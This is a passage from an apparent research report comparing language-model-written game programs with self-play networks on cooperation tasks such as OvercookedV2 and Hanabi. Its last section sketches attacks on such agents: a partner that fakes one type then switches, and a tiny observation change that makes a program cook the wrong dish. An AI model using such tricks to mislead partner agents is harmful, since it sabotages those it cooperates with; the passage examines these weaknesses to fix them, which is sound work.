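These games might appear in the language models' training data, so the researchers tested the models' recall of them. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but none of the four models tested could reproduce a layout exactly. Astra's programs still beat every earlier method's cross-play score on all six layouts.

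The researchers also designed two new layouts. In the first, self-play networks scored 90 with their own partners and 31 with others, while Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. In the second, the networks scored 80 and 36, while Astra's programs scored 81 and 77. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain most of the OvercookedV2 results.

For Hanabi, by contrast, the four models correctly answered 83% to 89% of the questions about the human conventions. Knowing the conventions probably helped their programs play with the bot even when the instructions didn't mention any.

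### What this implies about the earlier failures

Neither the coding agents nor the self-play networks practised with unfamiliar partners, so such practice is not essential for good cross-play in these games. Two other differences seem to matter more.

One is the goal. When the researchers told the language models to maximise only the self-play score, the more capable models wrote more specialised programs, which scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Ordinary self-play gives a network the same goal.

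The other is prior knowledge. A network that starts from random weights learns only from the score, and in the grounded layouts a private signal with no penalty scores better than a button with a 5-point penalty. A language model can infer that a stranger will understand the button. When GPT-6 Astra had to write each program in a single attempt, without any test games, its programs still had better cross-play than the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of ten environments. Much of the advantage therefore came from what the model could infer before any feedback.

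Programs may also cope better with unfamiliar situations. A rule such as "if the pot is full, fetch a plate" applies wherever the partner has left the plates, but a network may never have learned what to do when they are somewhere unfamiliar. The experiments didn't test this separately.

Still, programs written by the same model may share its tendencies. Programs written by different models also worked together, with higher cross-play scores in OvercookedV2 and Yokai than any earlier method, but those models may have learned from similar text. The Hanabi proxies are a more independent test, and with them Fable's programs did about as well as off-belief learning. None of the programs played with people.

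### Has anyone attacked these agents?

The main experiments on Cross Environment Co-Play, state blocking, R3D2 and the coding agents include no adversarial inputs or adversarial policies. A brief search for attacks on population-trained Overcooked agents found none. It also found no attacks on agents trained with off-belief learning, strong entropy regularisation or partner inference, but the search wasn't aimed at those methods, so some may exist.

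The closest evidence is about difficult partners. *PopGen* reports each agent's worst score over a fixed set of partners, but those partners weren't trained to make the agent fail. Chaudhary and colleagues trained agents with their adversary, then tested them with people.

An attack through the partner would need limits like those described earlier, to rule out saboteurs. Within those limits, an attacker could target how the agent infers its partner's type by behaving like one type and then switching to another.

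Altered observations might be a particular problem for the programs. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs for OvercookedV2, the cook adds up the numbers that mark a displayed recipe and assumes a recipe is displayed if the total is above zero. If an attacker could change one of those numbers from 0 to 0.01, the program would detect a recipe that nobody had displayed and might cook the wrong dish. The agent with the 0.05 threshold in the earlier lamp game had the same weakness. The cook's program is easy to fix because the true values are whole numbers, so it could round its observations before using them.
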